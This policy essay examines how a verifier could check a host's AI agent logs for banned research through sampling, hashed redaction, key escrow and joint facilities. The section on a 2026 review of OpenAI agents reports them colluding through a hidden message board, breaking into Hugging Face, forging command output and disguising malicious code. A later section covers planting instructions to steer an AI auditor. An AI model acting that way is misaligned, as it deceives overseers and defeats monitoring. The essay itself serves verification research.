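Sampling by project relies on the host's own labels. Cankaya suggests that the host supply a list of what each group of hashes contains. The sealed environment could check the list against the opened data, so the verifier would not have to trust it. Suppose the host names 500 projects and the verifier opens 30 sessions from each, 15,000 in all. A host that put its 200 prohibited sessions inside a lawful project of 20,000 would have only a 26 percent chance of getting caught. Every small lawful project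 would have sessions opened, whereas under the uniform sample a lawful project of ten sessions would have an 86 percent chance of having none opened.

Sampling by agent would mean choosing some agents and opening all their sessions. Inspectors could follow an agent's work from one task to the next, which would make its purpose easier to judge. But if 10,000 agents each ran 100 sessions and two of them did all the prohibited work, opening the same 15,000 sessions by sampling 150 agents would have only a 3 percent chance of catching the project.

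If the two sides fix the sampling rule in advance, the host can't learn what the verifier knows from any of these draws. But the host can infer the verifier's concerns from the rule. The size of a uniform sample reveals roughly the smallest project the verifier hopes to catch, and heavier sampling of certain projects would reveal which research it fears most.

### Challenges triggered by suspicion

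A good tip lets the verifier open far fewer records than random sampling from the full logs would require. If a whistleblower narrowed the search to 1,000 sessions, 50 of them prohibited, the verifier would need to open only 57, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding a prohibited one.

A verifier's suspicion may come from an instrument. Scher and Thiergart consider software that infers the type of work from a chip's power draw and its communication with other chips, with inspections when the software indicates a violation. They leave open how much access inspectors should then get, and how often. If the host can read the same instrument, it learns nothing new from the verifier's challenge.

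A challenge based on secret information can expose its source. If the verifier asked for the sessions that ran on 128 particular chips on one night in May, and only six employees knew about them, the host would have six suspects. The verifier might prefer to protect the whistleblower by staying silent or by waiting for the random draw to select those sessions.

The verifier could also hide the real target among 99 decoys. But it would have to choose all 100 challenges itself, because the host knows which numbers the joint draw produced and would notice any others. That would restore the freedom to choose that the joint draw takes away. A hundred challenges aimed at a rival's best research team could reveal more than 14,866 random ones would. Allowing a small quota of chosen challenges alongside the random sample would limit the damage, but protecting the verifier's sources would still conflict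 with protecting the host's secrets.

### What accumulates over several quarters

If the prohibited project continues at 200 sessions a quarter, the verifier can take smaller samples and wait. If the host opens 3,460 session records each quarter, the verifier has a 50 percent chance of catching the project within one quarter, 75 percent within two and 94 percent within four. Over the year, the host would open 13,840 of four million records, or 0.35 percent, which is roughly a quarter of the share it would open with the large sample. However, the project may run for a year before anyone notices, which is a long time in AI research.

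Lawful projects are exposed at the same rate. If a secret but lawful project also ran 200 sessions a quarter, there would be the same 94 percent chance that inspectors would read at least one of them within the year. At 14,866 sessions a quarter, the verifier would have read nearly 600,000 after a decade. That would still be 1.5 percent of all sessions, but a rival that kept them all could follow a line of research from one year to the next.

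The host gains little by spreading a fixed amount of work over time. If it ran its 200 sessions as 50 a quarter, verifiers using the large sample would have a 53 percent chance of catching it in each quarter and a 95 percent chance over the year.

If a project began and ended within one quarter, only that quarter's records could reveal it. Cankaya's design therefore lets the verifier challenge old hashes at any later date, so a cheating host would also have to anticipate tests that did not exist yet. But each new draw from the same quarter exposes more records. Four draws of 14,866 records would open 5.8 percent of a quarter's total and raise the chance of exposing a lawful ten-session project from 14 to 45 percent. The agreement would need to limit the total share of each quarter's records that the verifier may open, as well as the size of each draw.

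### Drawing a prohibited session without recognizing it

These probabilities assume that the verifier recognizes a prohibited session when it sees one. The sample of 14,866 would contain about three such sessions on average, and about one time in seven it would contain exactly one. If an inspector had only a 20 percent chance of recognizing each one, the chance of catching the project would drop from 95 to 45 percent. Getting back to 95 percent would take five times as many records, about 74,300.

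Even that assumes the inspectors' mistakes are independent. A host that told its agents to describe the project as routine maintenance would have disguised all 200 sessions in the same way. If the disguise had a 30 percent chance of fooling the inspectors completely, opening more records would expose more lawful work but could never raise the chance of detection above 70 percent, even if they opened all 1,000,000.

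The host and verifier should also commit to a definition of prohibited research and a test for it before the quarter begins. Otherwise, once they knew the sample, the host could argue for a narrower definition and the verifier for a broader one. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) addresses a similar problem in checking AI systems that can give different answers to the same request. Its protocol commits each step's measure and pass mark in a hash, because whoever records the step could otherwise choose both after seeing the result. The protocol assumes that the choice came first but cannot enforce this. Even with an early commitment, the test may still make errors.

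A verifier that checks outputs without judging their purpose can miss prohibited work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* requires the host to show that a randomly selected output is what a permitted computation would probably have produced from the recorded inputs. This limits how much information a hidden workload could smuggle out. But if the rules covered only which models the host may run, an agent doing prohibited research on an approved model would pass, because the model did produce that output from those inputs.

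## Redaction and AI summaries made by the host

Under random sampling, inspectors would still read about 15,000 sessions in full. The host could show much less of each one by redacting the sensitive parts or by providing a summary instead of the full record. Either way, the host would decide what the verifier sees, even though its own compliance is in question.

### Withholding a field without breaking the hash

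If the host hashes a session record as one long string, it cannot black out a single word without changing the hash, and the verifier cannot tell an honest cut from a forgery. Hashing each field separately solves this. For field j of session i, the host draws a fresh salt sᵢⱼ and computes

cᵢⱼ = H(i ‖ j ‖ sᵢⱼ ‖ fᵢⱼ)

where fᵢⱼ is the content of the field. The eight field hashes become the leaves of a small Merkle tree, and the root of that tree takes the session's place in the large tree of 1,000,000 sessions.

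To reveal part of a session, the host hands over the fields it is willing to show, with their salts, and only the hashes of the others. The verifier hashes the visible fields, combines the results with the hashes it received to compute the root of the small tree, and then follows the usual inclusion path to the published root. If the host had altered a visible field or swapped two of them, the result would not match. Cryptographers call a signature redactable if it still holds for the rest of a document after someone removes parts of it. Signing the root of such a tree is a simple way to make a redactable signature.

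Suppose the verifier samples a lawful session in which an agent repaired a billing program. The host withholds two fields and attaches a code from a list both sides agreed on beforehand.

| Field | What the verifier receives | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Find out why last night's invoice run failed and repair it" | |
| Reasoning | The agent suspects a date format, tests the idea and confirms it | |
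| Code | Nine changed lines in the billing program | |
| Tool calls | Hash only | S: security of internal systems |
| Data | Hash only | C: customer information |
| Results | The invoice run finishes; all 40 tests pass | |
| Time | 02:10 to 02:31 | |
| Compute used | One H100 for 0.35 hours | |

Besides the six visible fields, the host sends six salts, two hashes and the inclusion path, which total 896 bytes. The verifier can confirm that the visible fields are unchanged and that the host fixed the contents of the two redacted fields before the challenge. It cannot confirm that the reason codes for the redactions are true. Requiring the host to sign the codes would, however, give the verifier evidence against the host if it later saw a redacted field and found its code false.

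*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a coarser version of the same idea. In its system, an AI auditor that the owner does not control answers questions about private files. The owner hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs a hash of the list. The auditor checks each file it opens against the list and stops the audit if one does not match.

Two redactions are enough in the billing example because only two fields contain secrets. In the session about the model's working memory, the engineer's idea appears in the prompt, the reasoning, the code and the results, and the data field contains customers' documents. The host would have to withhold five of the eight fields, and the verifier would have to judge the session's purpose from a list of commands, the times and the chip-hours. Dividing the record into smaller pieces would help a little. The host could give each line its own leaf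 and withhold only the lines that mention the idea. For a session of 10,000 lines, this would require 320 kilobytes of hashes.

### Letting a model do the cutting

Redacting 14,866 sessions by hand would be slow, so a host would probably use an AI model. The host would give the model the full record and a list of what to remove, such as customers' names, passwords, network addresses, unpublished methods and references to military units. The host would also list what to keep, especially anything that shows the session's purpose, such as whether the agent trained a model and on what data.

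If the model only chooses which lines to withhold, its output is a list of line numbers with reason codes, and the verifier can still check every remaining line against the hash. A summary is new text, so a sentence such as "the agent repaired a billing program and trained no model" appears nowhere in the record, and the verifier can't check it against any hash of the record. Scher suggests an extreme form of summary for checking code, experiment logs and research documents, in which the model reads everything and outputs only findings that bear on compliance.

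A redacting model can miss a secret or remove too much. If each of the 14,866 sessions held 20 secrets and the model caught 99.9 percent of them, about 300 would still reach the verifier. The host can guard against missed secrets by checking the redacted text again before releasing it. The verifier cannot check for excessive removal, because it never sees what the model cut. So even a host with no violation to hide would tune its model to remove too much.

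### Three reviewers and 1,300 transcripts

The closest thing to a test of these methods came in August 2026, when OpenAI let three outside researchers examine logs of an attack by its agents. The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The month before, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

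OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers also had a copy of the agents' message board, which let them test the selection. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that its selection covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple text search, and the reviewers traced 99 of 100 randomly drawn messages to agents in the combined set. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI as forthcoming throughout, so even a cooperative host's selection can omit most of the relevant activity, and the reviewers needed a second, independent record to detect the omission.

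Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them in sections. They told it to list any entries that showed a particular behavior, explain them and rate their importance from 1 to 5. They ran twelve such sweeps. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The computing cost about $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, 14,866 sessions of similar length would cost around $4.6 million, although most ordinary sessions would be far shorter.

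The summaries were unreliable:

- In the test with 15 messages about the attack, a more thorough search by OpenAI later found the authors of six in the same transcripts. The first search had missed at least half of those it could have found.
- A sweep for forged command output found 96 cases but missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.
- One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers did not notice the missing data for some time.
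- An attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labeled it as routine diagnostics. The summary did not make clear that this was deception.

The reviewers gave the last error as an example of how GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5 percent of the attackers had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. These results cover searching and summarizing, and do not measure how often a redacting model would miss passwords or cut harmless text.

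In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also tampered with the tool that runs their commands, so the logs showed output that the commands had not produced. The cases the reviewers found were all small tests. But even if OpenAI had hashed its logs as it recorded them, the hashes would have matched the forged records.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign of redaction, but the review was limited in other ways. OpenAI set the dates it could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well the company's safeguards had worked. The reviewers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

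OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the review. It removed details of the main model's training, the agents' budgets and how their software environments reset. The reviewers' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. According to OpenAI's incident report, the review informed the company's analysis, but the reviewers did not see that report before publication.

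To show readers how much the cuts mattered, the reviewers stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Making that statement required reading the originals, so a treaty verifier that received only redacted records could not make it. The reviewers also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected their judgment calls about redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

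### When the host has something to hide

OpenAI invited its reviewers, but the host in the example has 200 prohibited sessions. About three of those would appear in a sample of 14,866, and the host would run the filter on all of them. Scher thinks records that a host submits on request are weaker evidence than full-time auditors inside the organization would provide. How much weaker they are depends on the checks around the filter.

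The two sides could agree on the model and its instructions in advance and publish a hash of both, so that the host could not swap in a model that flags less. But a host that knows the model and instructions can reword the log until the model produces a harmless summary, and only then commit to the log. Drawing the instructions at random from an agreed pool after the host has committed would make such rewording less useful. It would not stop the host from planting text in its files to steer the model, such as a comment telling any AI reader to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from the auditor, which has to read the raw files. His system instead records every file the auditor reads, so that the owner cannot later deny having planted the instruction. The owner keeps the full record, however, so the verifier would need some power to compel its release.

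Someone could also check the summary by rerunning the agreed model on the committed log. This catches a host that wrote the summary itself, but it works less well against one that ran the model many times and submitted the summary it liked best. If one run in 20 left out the incriminating step, 59 runs would give the host a 95 percent chance of getting at least one such summary. The parties could prevent this by fixing the model's random choices with a number drawn after the host commits to the log, provided that the software then gives exactly repeatable output. The rerun needs the whole log, so it has to happen somewhere the host does not control and where the verifier cannot see the log.

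Spot checks of unredacted originals need no such place, but they reveal many secrets. A guilty host would doctor only the three prohibited sessions in the sample and redact the other 14,863 honestly. The verifier would have to see about 9,400 originals for a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the three. It would need about 1,360 for a 25 percent chance, almost as many as the 1,440 full sessions it would need for the same chance if the host had redacted nothing. Random spot checks therefore spare an honest host almost no disclosure. They become worthwhile only if the visible fields help the verifier choose which originals to request.

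A limit on how much the host may withhold has a similar weakness. If the host could withhold up to 1 percent of the sampled sessions entirely, it could hide 148 of them, and it needs to hide only three. A limit on the share of text withheld also helps little, because a single sentence in the prompt may be all that reveals the project. Limits do stop a host from redacting everything, and an agreement could ban redaction of some fields, such as time and compute used.

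### What the gaps give away

Redaction can also reveal something about the host's secrets, because readers can see where information was removed. OpenAI replaced certain numbers in the agents' messages with placeholders such as "[large budget]". A reader learns that the agent's budget was large compared with its peers', and that OpenAI regards the figure as a trade secret. A less descriptive placeholder would have revealed less, but it would also have hidden that another agent handed over its work because the newcomer had more budget left. From the notes marking the other cuts, competitors can learn which subjects OpenAI considers worth protecting.

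The length of redacted text is the easiest clue to remove. If the host blacks out a project's name letter for letter, a verifier with a list of candidate names can rule out those of a different length. Placeholders of one standard size prevent this. Clues from context are harder to remove. In the session about working memory, the host could withhold every mention of the idea and still leave commands that run one test on long documents and another that measures memory use, from which an expert might guess the idea.

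Reason codes reveal information when counted across many sessions. Suppose 2 percent of the 14,866 sampled sessions carried a code for military secrets. The verifier could then estimate the military's share of all sessions in the data center to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Using a single code for all kinds of secrets would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to prove that a code was false.

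Writing style can identify people. An engineer's spelling, phrasing and abbreviations might match her public posts, and a verifier that recognized her could track which team worked on what. A model could rewrite her prompts in neutral language, but the rewritten text would no longer match the hash. Rewriting also loses meaning. Because OpenAI limited verbatim quotation, Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase many passages of the agents' reasoning. They marked the parts they were not sure they had understood, and left out one passage because a paraphrase would have seemed more precise than their understanding of it.

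### Covered equipment and logged-off computers

Arms control has rules for an inspected state that wants to hide things. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of a particular site. The inspected state must let the inspectors in but may negotiate what they see, an arrangement known as managed access. It may:

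- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether the chemicals listed in the treaty, or what remains after they break down, are present or absent;
- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

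The state must still allow as much access as it can, and it may not use these protections to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

An agreement on agent logs could include the same duty. A host that withheld the code field would then have to give the verifier something in its place, such as one file of the verifier's choosing or a reading by a single inspector on the host's screen. This would be enough for the billing program, but it might not be for a valuable research idea, because the inspector who reads it will remember it.

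Covering a machine hides less than hashing a field, because inspectors can still see the machine's size and which pipes lead to it. A hash of a prompt doesn't reveal whether the prompt concerns invoices or a new way to train models. Testing for the presence or absence of a substance depends on the treaty's lists of chemicals, and a comparable test for logs would need an equally definite list of prohibited research.

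Logs are easier to inspect than chemical plants in one respect, because a host can commit to them before an inspection. At a chemical plant, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before it must let them into the site, which gives it time to remove evidence. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime, but the treaty exempts people and their private cars from being searched on the way out. That may be tolerable when the evidence is a reactor vessel, but a hard drive fits in a pocket. If the host had already committed to its logs, however, it would gain nothing by carrying them out, because it would still have to open any record that the verifier named.

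According to Scher, no state has yet used its right to a challenge inspection. The managed access rules for these inspections have therefore never been tested against a state trying to use them to hide a violation.

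## Escrow with neutral parties

With redaction, only the host has the complete logs. Under escrow, the host gives its records, or the keys to them, to a third party that releases them only on agreed conditions. The host then can't destroy the evidence or, under some arrangements, refuse to open it. The North Korean scheme of Philippe and colleagues is called an escrow but isn't one in this sense.

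### Who can read the logs and who can block their release

| Arrangement | Who can read the logs before release | Who can release them | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral party holds readable logs | The neutral party, and anyone who breaks into its archive | The neutral party | The neutral party |
| A neutral party holds encrypted logs and the host keeps the key | Only the host | The host | The host |
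| Several parties each hold part of the key | Only the host, unless enough holders combine their parts | An agreed number of holders | Enough holders to leave the others short, or whoever stores the only copy of the encrypted logs |
| The host keeps the records under seal | The host, if it made the records | The host | The host |

A neutral party holding readable logs could search them for the verifier and pass on only what is relevant to compliance. The host would have to trust the neutral party's staff, computers and government, whose courts or intelligence agencies might demand a copy.

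If the logs are encrypted and the host keeps the key, the custodian sees only the number and size of the files, and padding can hide most of that. The host can no longer claim that a disk failed. It can still refuse to hand over the key or claim to have lost it, though a 32-byte key is easy to keep on a card in a safe. The host should use a different key for each session, computed by hashing a master key together with the session number, so that handing over one session's key opens only that session. The custodian cannot tell an encrypted log from random noise, so the verifier still needs random challenges, and each decrypted record must match the hash the host published earlier.

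A seal is a tag or wrapper that nobody can open without leaving a trace. It adds little protection to logs the host wrote itself, because the host has other copies and the hashes already expose changes. It is more useful for records made by the verifier's instruments, such as taps on a data center's cables, because the host must not alter these records and the verifier must not take them home.

### Splitting a key among five holders

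Secret sharing divides a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. When three holders are needed, the method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two.

Suppose the key is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The host picks two random numbers, here 15 and 8, and forms a polynomial of degree 2 whose value at x = 0 is the key:

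f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x²

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 97. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 65. The value of f(2) is 104, so holder 2 receives the remainder, 7. Holders 3, 4 and 5 receive 62, 36 and 26. The host then erases the polynomial.

To recover the key, three holders work out where their parabola crosses x = 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula is

3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 195 − 21 + 62 = 236

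and 236 leaves a remainder of 42. For holders 2, 3 and 4, the multipliers are 6, −8 and 3. The sum is −346, which also becomes 42 after adding 97 four times. Every other trio has its own multipliers and gets the same answer.

Two holders together learn nothing about the key. For each of the 97 possible keys, exactly one curve fits that key and their two points, so every key remains equally likely, however much computing power they have. A real system would use a 256-bit key and a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶.

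Anyone who rebuilds a key can read everything it encrypts, so the host in the example should split each session's key separately. Each holder would store 32 megabytes of shares for the quarter's 1,000,000 sessions. A dishonest host could hand out five numbers that do not lie on one curve, so that different groups of three holders would rebuild different keys. In an extension called verifiable secret sharing, the host publishes extra values that let each holder check its own share.

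### Blocs that can force or stop a release

If any k of n holders can rebuild the key, k holders acting together can force a release and n − k + 1 can block one. With five holders and a threshold of three, both numbers are three, so the holders effectively decide by majority. Raising the threshold to four would make a forced release harder, but any two holders could then block a release. With a threshold of two, any two holders could open the logs, and it would take four to keep them closed.

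Suppose the five holders are the host, an ally of the host, the verifier, an ally of the verifier, and Switzerland. Switzerland would decide every disputed case, and both sides would put pressure on it. If the host and the verifier instead held one share each and three neutral states held the rest, either side would need two of the neutrals to open the logs. But the three neutrals could then read the logs without telling anyone, because combining shares leaves no trace.

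A two-layer key prevents that. The host splits each key into two random halves, gives one to the verifier, and divides the other among the three neutral states so that any two can rebuild it. Reading anything then takes the verifier and at least two neutral states. The host can stop a release only by winning over two of the three.

No choice of shares can replace neutral parties altogether. If every holder sides with either the host or the verifier, either the verifier's allies can open the logs on their own or the host's allies can block access.

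### Release and destruction dates

An agreement can also set a date for opening the logs. After five years, many of the ideas in them would be common knowledge, so opening them would harm the host less. But a violation discovered after five years might be too late to remedy. A release date therefore works mainly by deterring officials who expect to still be in office, or still accountable, when it arrives.

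The host could encrypt the logs so that they open only with a value that drand, a public randomness service, will publish at a set time, rather than rely on the key holders to combine their shares on the date. Neither side could then delay the opening. A large enough group of drand's operators could still open the logs early, and if the service shut down before the set time, nobody could open them.

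A destruction date protects an honest host from an archive that keeps growing. With a three-of-five split, the key can't be recovered once three holders have erased their shares, even if the other two keep theirs. But holders can't prove that they kept no copy, so the host has to trust at least three of them. A guilty host would try to delay any dispute until the date passed, so an open challenge should suspend the destruction of the records it concerns.

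### Iran's sealed recordings

The best-documented case of a host keeping records under seal began in February 2021, when Iran was about to stop, under a new law, most of the extra monitoring it had accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a "temporary bilateral technical understanding", reached two days before the deadline, that let some of the monitoring continue for up to three months. The agency's cameras and meters would keep running, but the recordings would stay under seal in Iran so that, if Iran returned to the deal, the agency could reconstruct what had happened.

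According to Arms Control Today's *Iran Agrees to Extend Inspections of Nuclear Sites*, Iran promised to hand over the recordings once sanctions eased. Its atomic energy organization said it would erase them all if the sanctions were still in place at the May deadline. The deadline thus put pressure on the sanctions talks.

On 24 May the two sides extended the arrangement by one month. Four days later Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding and had only decided not to erase the recordings for up to a month. The IAEA reported in September that, after that month ended, it heard only informally that the equipment was still running. The equipment did not transmit to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, and under standard practice inspectors had to service it at least every three months, a limit that passed in late August.

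In September Iran let inspectors replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under both the agency's seal and Iran's. According to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*, the old memory cards were almost full.

Part of the record was already missing. After an incident in June 2021 at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. They recovered the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran allowed new cameras there in December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

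In June 2022 the agency's board criticized Iran over a separate matter, and Iran had all the equipment from the 2015 deal removed, including 27 cameras. By then the sealed recordings covered more than 15 months. The agency warned that it might still be able to use them if the cameras were back within three to four weeks, but the cameras were not returned in that time. Iran's envoy had earlier said there would be no access without full restoration of the nuclear deal, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*. In November 2022 the IAEA explained that even with access, it would have to check the recordings against Iran's declarations and other records, and the months without cameras would remain hard to account for.

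In 2023 Iran let the IAEA install cameras at workshops in Esfahan, again without giving it access to the recordings. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the agency also proposed installing cameras at Natanz and running a limited number of consistency checks on the stored data during its regular service visits. Iran called the proposals "not acceptable".

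In 2022 IAEA inspectors put cameras and recordings in storage at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Esfahan. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. The following month, Israeli and American attacks hit the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop in Esfahan. The IAEA listed the damage in September 2025 but did not account for the recordings. None of these reports shows that the agency gained access to any of the recordings made since February 2021.

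The arrangement kept cameras recording for 15 months when there would otherwise have been no footage. But Iran held the only copies and would release them only after a political settlement that the IAEA could not bring about. An encrypted copy in Vienna, with the key split among several states, would have survived both the incident at Karaj and the bombing. However, Iran would have had to accept that others could open it without its consent, and control over access was its main leverage.

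### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Source-code review centers are a precedent for letting outsiders read a company's secrets. Microsoft and Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, have opened sites where government officials can inspect source code. The most thorough center was the one that Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, opened in Banbury, England, in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. It examined the products Huawei sold to British phone networks.

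Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei's employees were checking Huawei. The government then gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a leading part in senior appointments and set up an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was its deputy chair. Outside auditors checked each year that the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

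The reviewers could read source code, but they struggled to confirm that it was the same code that ran in the networks. Building software twice from the same source often gives slightly different files, and Huawei's build process was too disorderly for the reviewers to tell whether the code matched. In its early years the board reported that the center's work sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, but in 2018 and 2019 it offered only limited assurance. Its 2019 report described serious, systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, including one product with 70 full copies of four versions of the same security library. British experts did not believe that the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

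Agent logs have the same weakness, since a host can log one computation and run another.

Banbury also shows how much a host gives away by letting others read its code. GCHQ defends British networks and spies on foreign ones, so a flaw found in Huawei's code could be useful to it in both roles. Huawei accepted this risk because it wanted to sell to British phone companies. The United States and China would have no comparable commercial reason to open their AI research to each other. Even with the center in place, the British government ordered phone companies in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions threatened to make Huawei replace its chips with ones that British experts could not vouch for.

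### Finding neutral custodians

Few states could stay neutral between the United States and China, because most candidates depend on one or both for trade, technology or protection. An international body would also face suspicion of bias. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors, and the head of its nuclear program reportedly said they came from three European countries with "harsh political behaviors". The agency's director general called it extreme and unjustified to link inspectors to their governments' statements, but Iran had the legal right to refuse the inspectors.

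*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids the need for a neutral party. The United States and China would lead the council that governs the agreement, and each would run its own verification. Scher and colleagues accept that this arrangement risks leaking sensitive information.

Splitting the key among several states makes neutral escrow easier to arrange, because no single state has to be trusted by both sides. Three moderately independent states would be enough if neither side could win over two of them. If only one such state existed, it would hold the deciding share and face all the pressure.

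### Protecting the archive from theft

A custodian that held readable logs from several countries would have the most valuable collection of AI research in the world. A small state would have to defend it against the intelligence services of both superpowers. A thief could carry away three months of the example data center's logs on one hard drive.

Encryption and split keys make the archive much less attractive to thieves, who would have to steal the files and the shares of three of the five holders from different governments. The holders can regularly replace their shares without changing the key by adding the values of a new random curve that equals zero at x = 0. In the example, adding 20x + 3x² changes the first three holders' shares to 88, 59 and 52, which still give 42. Old and new shares do not work together, so a thief would have to steal three from the same period.

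Keeping the encrypted files on the host's soil adds another barrier, because even a corrupt majority of the key holders would have nothing to decrypt. But the host could destroy the files, as Iran threatened to do, or lose them in a war. The agreement could treat missing files like a refused challenge.

Keeping a second copy abroad protects the verifier if the copy at home is destroyed, but it gives thieves another place to steal the logs. The host could instead split each encrypted file so that either half alone is random noise, and store one half at home and the other abroad. Thieves would then have to break into both places, but the host could still block a release by destroying its half.

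Even if all of this worked, whoever opened a session would read it in full, including any research ideas. Preventing that would require sending the files to a joint site that processes them and releases only an agreed result.

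## Joint facilities when neither side trusts the other's chips

A joint evaluation facility is a guarded site that processes the host's records and lets only an agreed result leave. Inspectors could learn whether a session broke the rules without reading anyone's research ideas. But the site needs computers, and each side has reason to distrust any the other supplies. The verifier's computer could leak what it reads, perhaps through the timing of its answers, and the host's could report every session as compliant even if some broke the rules.

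Using a computer from a neutral company would not resolve the distrust. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no circuits, and even inspection with an electron microscope would almost certainly not reveal it. He also doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments.

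### The warhead inspector's pass-or-fail box

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades ago. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but the warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. An information barrier measures the radiation, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only pass or fail. One such system, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect in full. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware that performs a single operation on a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

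Both sides must approve the device. The inspectors must authenticate it, which means confirming that it measures correctly and has no hidden switch that lets a fake pass. The host must certify it, which means confirming that it is safe to use and cannot leak the measurement. These needs conflict because the host will not let inspectors take home a device that has measured a warhead, and inspectors will not trust a device that the host has held alone.

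Cankaya writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with all but extremely minimal chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Checking an agent session takes far more complex hardware than checking a radiation spectrum, and a single H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors.

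### One sampled session, step by step

In a working paper of June 2026, Cankaya proposes that at least three parties, the host, the verifier and a third party, each bring their own computer, so that both sides need not trust any one machine. The computers do the same work side by side, and no result leaves unless their results match. They are all in the host's data center, so the records never leave the building, even encrypted. Each computer should come from a different supply chain and share as little code as possible with the others, so that one flaw does not affect them all.

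A lawful session would go through the system like this:

1. While the agent works, network taps hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. A tap can surround as few as several hundred chips, so it can record an agent's exchanges with its model even when they never leave the building.
2. The host stores the traffic and lists which hashes cover which files.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the evaluation room over a one-way link.
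4. The host supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching entries from its list and the settings needed to rerun the computation. Every computer receives an identical copy.
5. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and rebuilds the files.
6. Each reruns the model on the recorded input and compares the new output with the recorded one.
7. Each applies the agreed compliance test, such as whether the model is on an approved list and whether the output shows a banned use.
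8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides in the agreed format. For a lawful session, it may be no more than the hashes that the verifier sent in.

Step 6 needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex for even their owner to secure fully. Cankaya therefore divides each party's equipment into a simple controller and a fast AI chip. The controller gives the chip the recorded input but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised chip has to do the computation instead of copying the answer.

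If the host cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the host may have misstated the workload or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves the form of that investigation to negotiators. He warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every glitch as a violation, but a host could cheat with less risk if it could blame everything on glitches.

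### Which parts both sides have to trust

| Part | Who has to trust it | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber splitters and one-way links | Both sides | Inspection under a microscope; swapping parts out for laboratory tests |
| Walls and other barriers to hidden signals | Both sides | Guards, inspections, and sensors for radio and sound |
| The host's controller | The host | Its own supply chain |
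| The verifier's controller | The verifier | Its own supply chain |
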